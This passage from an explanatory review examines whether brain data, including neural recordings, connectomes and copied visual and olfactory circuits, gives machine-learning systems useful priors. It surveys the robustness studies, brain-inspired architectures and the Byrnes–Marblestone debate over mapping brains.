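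To do that, someone would have to take the gene expression from an atlas, infer the rules from a connectome, and keep both fixed while the network learned. The data for this hardly exist. Kovács and colleagues point out that the work requires the connections, physical contacts and gene expression of the same cells, and that researchers had measured these separately in flies and zebrafish. The expression data would ideally come from the weeks when the brain is wiring itself, because an adult neuron may have switched off genes that guided its axon. A fair test would compare how many examples this network and one with a scrambled rule matrix need to learn a new task, just as the fly studies compare real wiring with null wiring.

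## Training AI on recordings of brain activity

Recordings of neural activity are more plentiful than matched data on genes and connections, and engineers can use them without knowing the wiring. Experimenters show an animal pictures and record how its neurons respond. Engineers then train an artificial network to perform a task and, at the same time, to respond to the pictures as the animal's neurons did. Researchers call this neural co-training. If the brain's responses reflect evolved priors, the network should acquire some of those priors.

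### Two targets in one loss

Training reduces a loss, a number that measures a network's errors. In co-training the loss has two parts:

total loss = task loss + α × brain loss

The task loss falls as the network labels more images correctly. The brain loss falls as the network's internal activity becomes more like the recordings, and α sets the weight of the brain loss. When α is 0, the network trains on the task loss alone, as in ordinary training.

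Engineers measure the brain loss in two main ways. In response prediction, an extra output layer predicts how strongly each recorded neuron responds to an image. Representational matching compares responses to pairs of images. If a mouse's neurons respond almost identically to two photographs, the network's units should too, though no unit has to match any particular neuron.

A network that gained a useful prior this way would learn more from the same labels. It might need fewer labels, or stay accurate on kinds of images missing from its training. Most co-training experiments have tested only the second benefit, called robustness.

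### Mouse recordings and noisy pictures

Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, tried representational matching with mice. They showed the animals 5,100 greyscale photographs for half a second each and recorded about 8,000 neurons at a time in the primary visual cortex. A neuron's response to the same picture varies a good deal from one viewing to the next, and most pictures appeared only once. Li and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict the neurons' responses, and calculated the similarity of each pair of pictures from its predictions. Similarity runs from −1 to 1. For one pair of pictures, the penalty is

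(arctanh *s* − arctanh *t*)²,

where *s* is the similarity in the artificial network and *t* is the similarity in the mouse. The arctanh function stretches the scale near its ends. If the mouse's similarity is 0.9 and the network's is 0.6, the penalty is 0.61. If they are 0.5 and 0.2, the gap is the same but the penalty is only 0.12.

Li and colleagues then trained an 18-layer convolutional network to sort small photographs into ten categories. With the heaviest random noise added to the test images, the network trained on mouse data labelled about 50% correctly, compared with about 20% for the same network trained without that data. The network trained on mouse data did slightly worse on clean images. Similarities taken directly from the raw recordings did not give the same improvement.

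They also tested the networks against adversarial attacks, which search for the smallest change to an image that makes a network mislabel it. The table gives the median size of that change, with pixel brightness running from 0 to 1. Higher numbers mean a more robust network.

| Second training target | Largest change to any pixel | Overall size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
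| Similarities from another artificial network | 0.0028 | 0.11 |
| Mouse similarities, shuffled | 0.0030 | 0.11 |
| Mouse similarities | 0.0034 | 0.13 |

At least half of the improvement in each column also appeared with the shuffled similarities, which contain no information about which pictures produced similar activity in the mouse's neurons. Even the best network in the table typically failed after changes smaller than one of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, raised the first measure to 0.029, but it takes a lot of computation and protects less well against kinds of attack not used in training.

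### Monkey recordings

Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021) used response prediction in *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*. They recorded 458 neurons in the primary visual cortex of two macaques viewing about 24,000 photographs. They trained one network on these recordings and used it to predict how the neurons would respond to 100,000 labelled images. They then trained a second network to produce both the labels and the predicted responses, using the same early layers for both tasks.

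Safarani and colleagues first checked that robustness could pass from one network to another in this way. They trained a network on distorted images, then used its responses to clean images as the second target for a new network. The new network became nearly as robust as the original in most cases, although its training included no distorted images.

The network co-trained on monkey data also did better than an ordinary one on 9 of 14 kinds of distortion, mainly noise, blur and digital artefacts, but not on weather effects. A network trained on shuffled responses showed no such benefit. Safarani and colleagues found that the co-trained network was more sensitive to edges and central objects than the others, but they did not show that this caused its robustness.

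Dapello, Kar and colleagues trained a network to match recordings from a different brain area, the macaque's inferior temporal cortex, where many neurons respond to whole objects. They reported that this made the network harder to fool with adversarial attacks and its behaviour more like people's. *Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs* (2022) argued that earlier studies had left it unclear whether brain data gave significant gains on complex natural images. It introduced a different measure of similarity and reported gains in both accuracy and robustness.

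### Matching the gains without a brain

Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024), in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, asked whether Li and colleagues had needed the mouse recordings. They calculated how similar each pair of images was from the pixels alone. These similarities had a correlation of 0.83 with those from the model of the mouse's visual cortex.

Pixel similarity gave some protection against random noise and one kind of attack, but not against another. Attias and colleagues then simplified the target to about 1 for image pairs with a pixel similarity above 0.8, about −1 for those below −0.8, and 0 for the rest. Networks trained on this target were about as robust as those trained on mouse data. Both failed against the same attack, which changes an image in small steps and keeps the steps that lower the network's confidence.

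The simplified target makes a network rely more on coarse patterns and less on fine detail, where the smallest harmful changes tend to be. This prior is useful, but an engineer can write it in a few lines of code. Similarly, in the study of newborn brain wiring, a simple small-world graph did as well as the real connections.

Attias and colleagues compared their method with no brain data other than Li's mouse data, so the method might not replace monkey data or recordings from higher visual areas. Safarani and colleagues had found that a preference for coarse patterns could not fully explain their own network's behaviour. But anyone making a new claim for brain data now has to show that it works better than a pixel-based comparison as well as a shuffled recording.

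### A digital twin that transfers between mice

Li and Safarani cleaned up their recordings with digital twins, like the one that Ding and colleagues used to compare neurons in the mouse map. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, built a digital twin of the mouse visual cortex from more than 900 minutes of recordings, which covered about 66,000 neurons in eight mice that watched natural videos.

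The network has four parts. One uses eye position to work out what the mouse sees, and another turns running speed and pupil size into a signal for how alert the mouse is. A core, which contains most of the network's capacity, extracts features from the video. For each neuron, a readout picks one location in the scene and combines the core's features there.

To model a new mouse, Wang and colleagues froze the core and trained only the other three parts. They scored predictions by their correlation with the real responses, adjusted so that a perfect model would score 1 despite the neurons' variability. With the frozen core, models reached a median score above 0.65 using less than 30 minutes of video from each new mouse, while networks trained from scratch on one mouse needed more than an hour. A score of 0.65 means that the model accounts for roughly 42% of the predictable variation.

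The twin also predicted responses to drifting stripes, flashing dots and moving noise, although it had been trained only on natural video. For the 11% of neurons most selective for the angle of an edge, the preferred angle in the model differed from the one measured in the animal by a median of 4 degrees.

Each neuron's readout includes 512 numbers that describe which features it responds to. In the mouse from the cubic-millimetre map, predictions based on these numbers were correct 68% of the time for a neuron's visual area, compared with 25% for guessing, and 32% of the time for its cell type, out of 11, compared with 9% for guessing.

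Because the core works for mice whose recordings were not used to train it, it must capture something that mice have in common. The likely causes are shared genes and shared experience, as with connections that recur in several flies. Laboratory mice grow up in much the same surroundings, so the core could contain a good deal that they all learned.

### More data, and a look inside

Andreas Tolias, whose group contributed to the studies by Li, Safarani and Wang, has since helped to build a much larger model. *OmniMouse* (Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of 2.3 million neurons from 73 mice, with 150 billion measurements of activity in total. That is about 65,000 measurements per neuron, or between 1.3 and 3 hours of recording at the microscopes' speeds. The model can predict a neuron's activity from the video, the neuron's own recent activity, the activity of other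 neurons, or any combination of these. It can also infer from neural activity where the mouse is looking or how fast it is running.

Making the model larger helped only up to about 80 million parameters, whereas adding data kept improving it, though modestly. Training a 5-million-parameter model on 323 recording sessions instead of 8 raised the correlation between its predictions and neural activity one second ahead from 0.18 to 0.22. When the model also received the video as input, the same increase in data raised the correlation from 0.25 to 0.32. These scores are not adjusted for the neurons' variability, so they are not comparable with Wang's.

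A model can predict brain activity well without working like the brain. In *How ‘Neural’ is a Neural Foundation Model?*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) showed moving patterns to Wang's model and compared the activity in each of its parts with recordings from the mouse's retina and visual cortex. Many units in the early layers responded strongly to everything, and these have no counterpart in the retina. The recurrent part, in which activity feeds back over time, came closest to the cortex. The readout reached its accuracy by combining many specialised features, which Bertram and colleagues consider biologically implausible.

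Wang and colleagues call the model only a "partial digital twin". An engineer who copied its core would get features that predict the activity of mouse neurons, but some of the steps that produce those features would not come from the mouse.

Wang and Willeke measured how well their networks predict brain activity in mice. Neither study tested whether starting from the core of such a network lets a model learn an engineering task from fewer examples, as a useful prior should.

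### Brain recordings as a safety aid

*NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a 2024 roadmap, argues that brain data could make AI systems safer. It gives the example of a network that confidently labels an image of a chihuahua "microwave" after a change too small for people to see. For small images, the networks most robust to such changes had needed about as much computation as GPT-3.5 and were still less robust than people. For larger photographs, the roadmap projects that human-level robustness would take orders of magnitude more computation than GPT-4.

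As a shortcut, it proposes copying a system that is already robust. Researchers would build digital twins of the brain's sensory areas, study how the twins form stable representations, and then build the same mechanisms into AI. A related proposal is to fine-tune AI systems directly on brain data, so that they interpret instructions and unfamiliar situations more as people do.

Evidence is mixed on whether being more brain-like makes a network safer. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared many existing models and found that scores on certain benchmarks of similarity to humans and brains were a good indicator of robustness to adversarial attacks. This correlation could arise because training for robustness makes networks more brain-like. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) found that a network can resist attacks and still sort images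 differently from people.

Individual neurons may also be less robust than the roadmap assumes. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (2022) compared artificial networks with neurons in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex and concluded that adversarially trained networks may already be as robust as those neurons. If that is right, matching single neurons may add little to adversarial training, and people's resistance to adversarial attacks would have to come from how the brain combines neurons or from later processing. Neural variability might also contribute. Li and colleagues removed it from their data, but *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) reports that it makes artificial networks more robust.

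The roadmap concedes that people, given their wars and biases, are a doubtful model of safe behaviour, and recommends copying only selected properties. Robust perception is one of the easier properties to isolate, but copying it would not give an AI system better goals. The roadmap treats the brain's reward functions as a separate problem.

### What a recording can pass on

The mice in Wang's study were between two and four months old, so they had been able to see for at least seven weeks. If Byrnes is right that most of what the visual cortex does is learned, co-training a network on recordings of their visual cortex would resemble distillation, in which engineers train one network to imitate the outputs of another that has already learned the task. The new network would acquire what had been learned, but not necessarily the ability to learn quickly.

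Whether evolution or experience supplied the structure in the recordings matters less to an engineer who only wants robust vision. To isolate what evolution supplied, researchers could record from pups as soon as their eyes open, co-train a network on those responses, and compare it with a network co-trained on adult responses. Retinal waves would already have influenced the pups' responses, but those waves are also a product of evolution.

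If the evolved prior lies mostly in training signals, as Marblestone suggested to Patel, recordings from the visual cortex may show the effects of those signals but not the signals themselves. To identify the signals, researchers would need to record from the hypothalamus and brainstem while an animal feeds, fights or plays. Zanichelli and colleagues report that large recordings from freely moving animals remain limited, and that tracking neuromodulators and neuropeptides is even harder.

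Recordings cover few neurons, even in the visual cortex. The OmniMouse data average about 7,100 neurons per session, or roughly one in 10,000 of the neurons in a mouse brain. All are excitatory cells in the visual cortex, and the mice only watched a screen with their heads held still. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that current methods can record at most about a million cortical neurons in a mouse. They note that no method has captured every spike from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once in any species.

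Ordinary images and videos are far cheaper than recordings, and networks have improved greatly without becoming more like brains. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) reports that networks built to perform well have become worse models of the inferior temporal cortex. Predicting neural responses makes brain data cheaper, because one set of recordings can supply training targets for any number of new images. Safarani and colleagues point out that this also reduces the need for animal experiments. But the predictions can't add information beyond what the recorded neurons revealed in response to the original images.

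The deciding test for an engineer would be to add brain recordings to one network's training data and ordinary images of equal cost to another's, then compare how well each learns a new task. Neither Li nor Safarani ran this test.

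## What happened when anatomy was copied into machine learning

Co-training transfers a brain's responses to a network. Engineers have also tried to copy the structure of brains, and some of these attempts are old enough to judge by their results. The most successful began with recordings from cat brains.

### From the cat's visual cortex to convolutional networks

Around 1960, Hubel and Wiesel recorded single neurons in the visual cortex of cats. Some neurons, which they called simple cells, responded to an edge at a particular angle in a particular place. Others, which they called complex cells, responded to an edge at a particular angle anywhere within a small region. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that each complex cell receives input from several simple cells that prefer the same angle at neighbouring positions. They inferred this wiring from the recordings, since nobody could trace it at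 the time.

In 1980 the engineer Kunihiko Fukushima built the Neocognitron, a network modelled on the visual cortex. One layer of units detected small local patterns, and each unit in the next layer responded if any of several neighbouring detectors had found its pattern. Fukushima stacked several such pairs of layers, so later units responded to larger and more complex shapes. He left out spikes, feedback connections and nearly all of the cortex's cell types.

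He also added something the cortex has no known way to enforce. All the units that looked for the same pattern used exactly the same weights, wherever they were in the image. The saving is large. Take an image of 28 × 28 pixels, or 784 in all, and a layer with one unit per pixel:

- If every unit sees every pixel, the layer has 784 × 784 = 614,656 weights.
- If each unit sees only a 5 × 5 patch, it has about 784 × 25 = 19,600.
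- If all the units share one set of weights, it has 25.

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) describes convolutional networks as ordinary dense networks with some weights removed and others forced to be equal. Such a network treats nearby pixels as related from the start, and when an object moves across the image, the network's response moves with it.

The Neocognitron learned by strengthening whichever units responded most. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a similar network with backpropagation to read handwritten postcodes, so its errors on the task determined the filters. Convolutional networks dominated image recognition for almost a decade after one won the ImageNet competition in 2012, according to *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (Smith, Brock and colleagues, 2023).

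Convolutional networks copied two steps from the cat's visual cortex. They look for small patterns everywhere in an image, then pool the results over neighbouring positions. The filters themselves are learned in training, and the first layers usually come to contain edge detectors much like the cortex's simple cells.

### A model of the monkey's visual cortex

VOneNet copied far more detail. To build it, Dapello, Marques and colleagues replaced the first block of a standard convolutional network with one based on measurements of the angles, sizes and stripe widths that neurons in a macaque's primary visual cortex prefer (*Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*).

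Their front end has 512 channels, half modelling simple cells and half complex cells. Each channel applies striped filters that fade towards the edges, with properties drawn at random from the measured distributions. The front end then adds random noise that grows with the strength of the response, as it does in real neurons. Its filters stay fixed, while training on ordinary labelled photographs sets the weights of everything after it. The model leaves out the connections between cortical neurons and the feedback from other areas.

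The table gives the percentage of images that four versions of one 50-layer network labelled correctly. The corruptions include noise, blur and simulated weather.

| Version | Clean images | Corrupted images | Adversarial attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.6 | 38.8 | 16.4 |
| Adversarial training | 62.4 | 32.3 | 52.3 |
| Training with added noise and altered styles | 74.1 | 52.6 | 17.3 |
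| Model of visual cortex in front | 71.7 | 40.0 | 51.1 |

The front end protected against adversarial attacks nearly as well as adversarial training did, with a much smaller loss of accuracy on clean images and no extra training. It helped little with corrupted images.

Most of the protection depended on the noise. Without it, accuracy under attack fell by 30.6 points, to about 20%, while accuracy on clean and corrupted images rose slightly. When Dapello and colleagues added only the noise to the ordinary network, they got less than half of the full improvement. The front end predicts the responses of real neurons about equally well with and without noise, so a closer match to the cortex can't explain the difference in robustness.

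The evidence is mixed on whether the monkey's exact statistics matter. Dapello and colleagues drew the filter properties evenly from the biological range instead of from the measured distributions, and robustness hardly changed. Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira (2023), in *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness*, repeated the comparison with a smaller network, smaller images and no noise. The measured distributions made the network about 8% more accurate, in relative terms, than an ordinary one on corrupted images. Sampling evenly instead lowered accuracy by about 9%, which wiped out the gain. The even sample contained many cells tuned to fine detail with combinations of properties that monkey cells lack, and these had a large influence on the later layers.

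*Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (Piper, Oliveira and Marques, 2024) then added a model of the retina and the visual thalamus before the model of the cortex. With both stages, relative accuracy on corrupted images rose by 18% in one type of network and 21% in another, while accuracy on clean images fell by about 4%. The model of the cortex alone had added 10% in the first type and only 3% in the second, so its benefit depends heavily on the network behind it.

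All of these tests used convolutional networks of modest size. They don't show whether copying the anatomy of the visual cortex would still help a model trained on hundreds of millions of images.

### The fly's smell circuit as a search method

An image search engine can't compare each query with billions of stored images, so it can give every image a short code, chosen so that similar images tend to get similar codes. This method is called locality-sensitive hashing, and it usually makes each code by combining an image's features using a few sets of random weights.

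Dasgupta, Stevens and Navlakha (2017), in *A neural algorithm for a fundamental computing problem*, noticed that the fly's mushroom body does something similar with smells. The few Kenyon cells that a smell activates, about 5% of the total, serve as its code. Dasgupta and colleagues copied the expansion to many more cells, the sparse random connections and the inhibition that leaves only the most active cells firing. They left out synaptic strengths and the dopamine teaching signals. They couldn't have copied the exact wiring, because nobody had yet mapped it in an adult fly.

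With a code of only four active cells, their method scored 44.8% on finding similar handwritten digits, compared with 16.0% for the usual method. However, that version used ten cells per input, each sampling about a tenth of the inputs:

fly method: 7,840 cells × 78 additions ≈ 612,000 operations

usual method: 4 combinations × 784 inputs × 2 operations ≈ 6,300 operations.

The fly method therefore did about 98 times as much arithmetic. Dasgupta and colleagues also tested a smaller fly network that matched the usual method's arithmetic, and it still found neighbours better at short code lengths. But in *A Connectome Test of the Fly Hashing Algorithm* (Senge, 2026), the usual method won on every dataset when it could do as much arithmetic as the larger fly network. The larger network does better only when both methods have the same number of active cells. That could matter on hardware where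 each active unit uses a lot of resources, but Senge did not test any such hardware.

By then researchers had mapped the real wiring, and Senge put it into the algorithm. Across both sides of three brains and one side of a fourth, the real wiring did slightly worse than degree-preserving rewirings, with a median difference of 1.6%. The feature that hurt performance most was that some smell channels reach many more Kenyon cells than others. Making the channels equal, with the total number of connections unchanged, improved the average score by 4% to 6%. The unevenness may still help a fly, perhaps by giving more cells to the smells of food, but it doesn't help a search algorithm.

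Other researchers copied the fly less closely. *Bio-Inspired Hashing for Unsupervised Similarity Search* (Ryali, Hopfield and colleagues, 2020) replaced the random connections with learned ones and beat earlier hashing methods. *Approximate Vector Set Search Inspired by Fly Olfactory Neural System* (2024) adapted the idea to searching collections of vectors. Cho and colleagues also mention a 2021 project in which a mathematical version of the mushroom body learned sparse word embeddings from text. These are lists of numbers that represent words, with most entries inactive. Large language models instead use dense embeddings, learned along with the rest of their weights.

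### Controllers modelled on a worm

The worm *C. elegans* backs away when someone taps its dish. Lechner, Hasani and Grosu (2018), in *Neuronal Circuit Policies*, used a model of the circuit behind this reflex to control machines. They kept the circuit's wiring and searched for new synapse and neuron parameters. The resulting controller did as well as deep networks on simple control tasks. After training in simulation, it also parked a small rover.

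Later versions, called neural circuit policies, kept only the general plan, in which signals pass from sensory neurons through interneurons and command neurons to motor neurons, and about 90% of the possible connections are missing. According to *Brain-Inspired Deep Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), such a controller with 19 neurons learned to drive a car from camera images. The full system also included a small convolutional network that processed the images first.

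Each neuron in these networks follows a differential equation, which takes time to solve numerically. *Physics-Informed Calibration of Aeromagnetic Compensation in Magnetic Navigation Systems* (2024) describes a newer version that trains and runs faster because it replaces the equation with an approximate formula. As with the fly's smell circuit, engineers made the method more practical by dropping biological detail. These controllers are small, and their success at steering doesn't show that a worm-like layout would help a network with billions of weights.

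### Why vision transformers caught up

Convolution was the most successful prior taken from the brain, but in 2020 a network that mostly lacked it outperformed convolutional networks. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cut each image into patches and gave them to a transformer, the type of network already used for language. A mechanism called attention lets every patch draw information from every other patch, and training determines which ones matter. The network starts with almost no information about which patches are neighbours and has to learn this from the images.

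Vision transformers lack much of the structure built into convolutional networks, which was a handicap when data was limited. With 9 million training images, a small vision transformer did much worse than a convolutional network that used a similar amount of computation, but with 90 million or more it did better. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained on about 300 million images, transformers needed only a quarter to half as much computation as convolutional networks to reach the same accuracy. The transformers had learned much of what convolution builds in. Patches close together ended up with similar position codes, and some parts of the early layers attended mainly to nearby patches.

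A prior helps by ruling out solutions. When training images are scarce, many wrong solutions fit them, and the prior removes a lot of these. With plentiful data, the images rule out most wrong solutions, and the prior may also exclude good ones. For example, a small convolutional filter can't compare opposite corners of an image in the first layer, but attention can.

Transformers outperformed convolutional networks partly because they were trained with more computation. Smith and colleagues trained convolutional networks on about 4 billion images and reached 90.4% accuracy on ImageNet, using roughly 110,000 hours of chip time. They estimated that a vision transformer that scored 90.2% would have needed 120,000 hours on the same chips. At that scale, the convolutional prior neither helped nor hurt much. Transformers still had a practical advantage because engineers can use similar components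 for images, text and other kinds of data.

### Where built-in structure still pays

Medical imaging often has little labelled data. In *Comparative Analysis of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Disease Classification* (2026), a convolutional network with 28 million parameters classified 96.25% of chest X-rays correctly, compared with 94.95% for a vision transformer three times its size.

Training on other images can make up for a missing prior. *Evaluating SAM-based and Convolutional Architectures in Thin Retinal Vessel Segmentation* (Fontaneli and Comin, 2026) tested networks that trace blood vessels, using between 16 and 600 training images. A transformer pre-trained on over a million medical images found thin vessels about as well as the best convolutional network, but a compact transformer trained from scratch did not. With 16 training images, the pre-trained transformer's overall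 score was 81.3%, and a convolutional network about 1,400 times smaller scored 81.1%. With 600 images, the transformer scored 92.2% and the small convolutional network 81.8%, though a much larger convolutional network reached 90.2%.

Engineers have also tried to give transformers some of convolution's advantages. *IBiT* (2025) adds learned masks that favour local patterns, which made transformers significantly more accurate on small datasets. *Grid-Preserving Knowledge Distillation* (2026) trains a transformer to imitate a convolutional network. Both priors are softer than convolution because the network can depart from them if the data support doing so.

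Some priors keep helping as models grow. The forces between atoms don't depend on which way a molecule is facing, and *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) found that building in this symmetry mattered more at larger scales. This is probably because the symmetry is exact, whereas the assumption that nearby pixels matter most is only a good approximation.

*Certified World Models* (2026) shows a limit of making networks larger. Its networks were trained on examples from a 50-degree slice of a circle and had to make predictions all the way round. Inside the slice, a large ordinary network beat a network 56 times smaller with rotation built in. Outside it, the large network's error was 10 to 155 times greater than the small one's. Adding rotated examples to the training data closed the gap, but that required knowing that rotation was the right thing to add.

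A prior from a brain is most valuable where data are expensive to collect or the new situation differs from the training data, but it has to suit the task. *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) cites David Wolpert's theorem that, without a prior suited to the task, no learning algorithm is better than all others across all tasks.

### Borrowed algorithms and later resemblances

Histories of AI often count other ideas as gifts from neuroscience, but many of them did not come from anatomy. Reward prediction error is the best known. It is the difference between the reward an animal or program expected and what it now has reason to expect:

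δ = *r* + γ*V*′ − *V*

Here *r* is the reward received, *V* and *V*′ are the future reward expected before and after it, and γ makes later rewards count for less. If *V* is 0.8, a reward of 1 arrives and no further reward is expected, δ is 0.2, so the learner raises its expectation.

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed temporal-difference learning in the 1980s, drawing on psychologists' theories of how animals learn from rewards. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that dopamine neurons in monkeys behave much as the algorithm predicts. They fire more after an unexpected reward and less when an expected one fails to arrive. Engineers had the algorithm before anyone found it in the brain, and they could not have learned it from a wiring map.

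Other resemblances appear only after training. Dapello and colleagues compared 30 networks and found that those whose activity best predicted neurons in a monkey's visual cortex were also the hardest to fool. The best predictors had gone through adversarial training, which uses no brain data. This suggests the resemblance arose because the brain and the networks reached similar solutions to similar problems, not because engineers copied the brain.

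### What today's leading models owe to anatomy

The companies that build the strongest models publish few details of their designs. Large language models whose designs are public are transformers, trained by backpropagation to predict text and then adjusted with rewards. The general idea behind them, simple units joined by weighted connections, came from neuroscience and dates from the 1940s. The reward stage often uses a form of prediction error, whose history is described above. No published design depends on a connectome, a cell atlas or measurements of particular neurons.

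Convolution is still anatomy's clearest contribution to AI, and engineers needed only Hubel and Wiesel's outline of the visual cortex to develop it. Marblestone's latest suggestion to Patel is similarly brief. He suggested that the cortex may be able to predict any part of its input from any other part, such as a sound from a sight, whereas a language model predicts the next word from the words before it. Patel asked whether engineers could give a transformer the same ability by changing what it has to predict during training. Marblestone thought that might work, though the brain may use a different learning algorithm to do it.

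## The dispute over whether maps would yield the priors in time to matter

AI has so far gained more from rough outlines of a few brain circuits than from any detailed map. Researchers disagree about whether much larger maps would change that, partly because they disagree about whether wiring data can explain what a piece of brain does. They also disagree about timing and safety, because AI may overtake people before the maps are finished, and the maps might speed up AI development.

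### What a map needs alongside it

Byrnes lists four ingredients for understanding a part of the brain well enough to simulate it:

- observations that limit the possible answers, such as wiring, recordings and the effects of damage
- an idea of what that part is for
- a candidate algorithm that could plausibly do the job
- enough hours of work to fit the other three together

The electric fish research had all four ingredients, and its wiring map was useful because the others were already in place. A connectome alone adds only to the observations.

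Byrnes also thinks that engineers can build brain-like AI without understanding most of the brain. The main example in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* is a group of about 30 neurons that produces rhythms in a lobster's stomach. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do most of what people can.) Researchers have the circuit's wiring diagram and have studied it for decades, but still can't fully explain how the rhythm arises. An engineer who needs a rhythm can write one in a line of code. Byrnes argues that if a circuit does something useful, people can work out what that is and program it, however convoluted the biology.

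Byrnes is most confident about this for the cortex, which predicts its inputs and chooses actions that bring reward. This leaves little reason to map the cortex synapse by synapse, and Byrnes expects maps to help far more with the hypothalamus and brainstem.

The circuits of the hypothalamus may be the hardest to explain. Byrnes imagines an instinct that helped human ancestors in 500 kinds of situation and harmed them in 499. Evolution would keep it, but nobody could neatly explain what it is for. Small evolved designs can be just as hard to explain. In 1996 Adrian Thompson used artificial evolution to design a circuit of 37 logic gates, and it behaved differently on chips that were supposed to be identical. A map of the hypothalamus would therefore supply observations where it may be hardest to come up with ideas about what the circuits are for.

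### Marblestone's programme and its price

Marblestone thinks neuroscience is short of data and wants to collect it on a large scale. The programme he described to Patel would map a whole mouse brain, the human steering subsystem, and the whole brains of several mammals with different social instincts. Comparing species would help locate instincts, as comparing male and female flies did.

Marblestone puts the cost at hundreds of millions to low billions of dollars. That assumes E11 Bio and others can map a mouse brain for $10 million to $30 million, more than 200 times less than the Wellcome estimate. The human part would still be expensive. Marblestone takes a human brain to be about 1,000 times the size of a mouse's, and Byrnes's division leaves at most a tenth of it for the steering subsystem:

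1,000 mouse brains × 10% = 100 mouse brains

100 × $10 million to $30 million = $1 billion to $3 billion.

With the ratio of 2,400 that Collins and colleagues use, the upper limit rises to between $2.4 billion and $7.2 billion. The hypothalamus alone would cost much less. Marblestone's budget is therefore plausible only at a price that nobody has yet achieved.

His precedent is the Human Genome Project, which spent about $3 billion on the first genome, or roughly a dollar per base pair. The cost then fell about a million-fold in ten years, because new machines read millions of DNA fragments at once. Parallel microscopes could similarly make imaging cheaper. But proofreading, the largest cost of a connectome, has no close equivalent in sequencing.

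### A microprocessor as a test case

A complete dataset may still not explain the system it came from. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested this on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer. Other researchers had traced the chip's wiring from photographs to produce a complete connectome of 3,510 transistors, and had built a simulation accurate enough to run video games.

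Jonas and Kording could therefore record every transistor and disable any of them. They also knew the correct explanation of how the chip works, which is that it fetches an instruction, decodes it, and then moves or adds numbers held in small stores called registers. They analysed the chip with methods neuroscientists use on brains, while it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

| Method | What it found | Why this explained little |
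|---|---|---|
| Disable one transistor at a time | 186 transistors were essential to only one game | They do general jobs, such as helping to add numbers |
| Compare each transistor's activity with screen brightness | A few tracked the brightness of the latest pixel | The five examples shown have no direct role in setting it |
| Average the activity of each region | Rhythms like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
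| Test whether one region's past activity predicts another's | Several real links between regions | It missed an obvious link in one of the games |
| Reduce all activity to six patterns | Some matched the chip's clock and its read-write signal | This did not show how the chip processes information |
| Group transistors by their wiring | Several "types", some with recognisable roles | The chip has only one physical type |

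A researcher who disabled transistors might have announced the discovery of "Donkey Kong transistors". *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (2014) had made a similar point with a parable. In it, a neuropsychologist studies computers damaged by hammer blows and correctly concludes that the video card is necessary for video, but still doesn't know how a computer works.

Jonas and Kording did not conclude that connectomes are useless, and they needed the chip's wiring diagram to simulate it. But the simulation worked because engineers know exactly how a transistor responds to its inputs, whereas neurons vary and respond partly at random. The wiring analysis was also limited to one algorithm, applied to the part of the chip that contains three of the registers.

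"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" suggests that better hypotheses would have been the clearest help. If the researchers had known that the chip contains adders, they could have searched the wiring for them. The damage experiments would also have been more informative if the chip had run chosen instructions instead of whole games. Both suggestions support Byrnes's view that observations need to be combined with ideas about purpose and algorithm.

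The test is less relevant to Marblestone's aim, because the processor does not learn and so has no learning rule, starting weights or reward signals to discover. Marblestone cites a later argument by Kording and Timothy Lillicrap that a network trained to calculate the digits of pi might have inner workings too complicated to explain. Even so, they argue, a short description of its architecture, learning rule, training data and objective would show how it came to work that way. Marblestone wants a description of this kind for the brain. It would include the priors, but a test on a microprocessor cannot show whether a map would reveal them.

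### Mapping innate drives before the cortex

Byrnes's strongest reason for mapping the steering subsystem is safety. Byrnes thinks that once researchers understand how the cortex learns, somebody will soon build superhuman AI that learns the same way. If nobody understands innate drives by then, its designers may want to make it compassionate but not know how. Byrnes therefore hopes researchers will understand the hypothalamus and brainstem first, ideally long before the cortex.

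Neuroscientists seldom study how the brain calculates reward signals. According to Byrnes, nearly all the best researchers with a talent for algorithms study the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, and ask how those signals change what an animal has learned. The largest mammalian brain maps so far are also of the cortex.

Work on the steering subsystem is slow too. In the comments on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* (2026), a commenter who is evidently Byrnes estimates that researchers carefully characterise about ten of the subsystem's several thousand groups of neurons each year. At that rate, they would need almost 390 years to cover the 3,875 clusters that the mouse atlas lists in its three deep groups. A connectome could help researchers choose which groups to study first, though it would not identify the cells responsible for compassion.

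Byrnes's *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) also proposes what to look for, sketching how innate reactions could give rise to compassion, friendship, spite and a sense of justice. As in Marblestone's spider example, the difficulty is that the genome can't specify in advance which neurons will come to represent a friend. A map could help test this sketch by showing whether the proposed pathways exist. Byrnes worries that human social drives may differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees. If so, a mouse map would not be enough, and researchers would need the expensive human part of Marblestone's programme.

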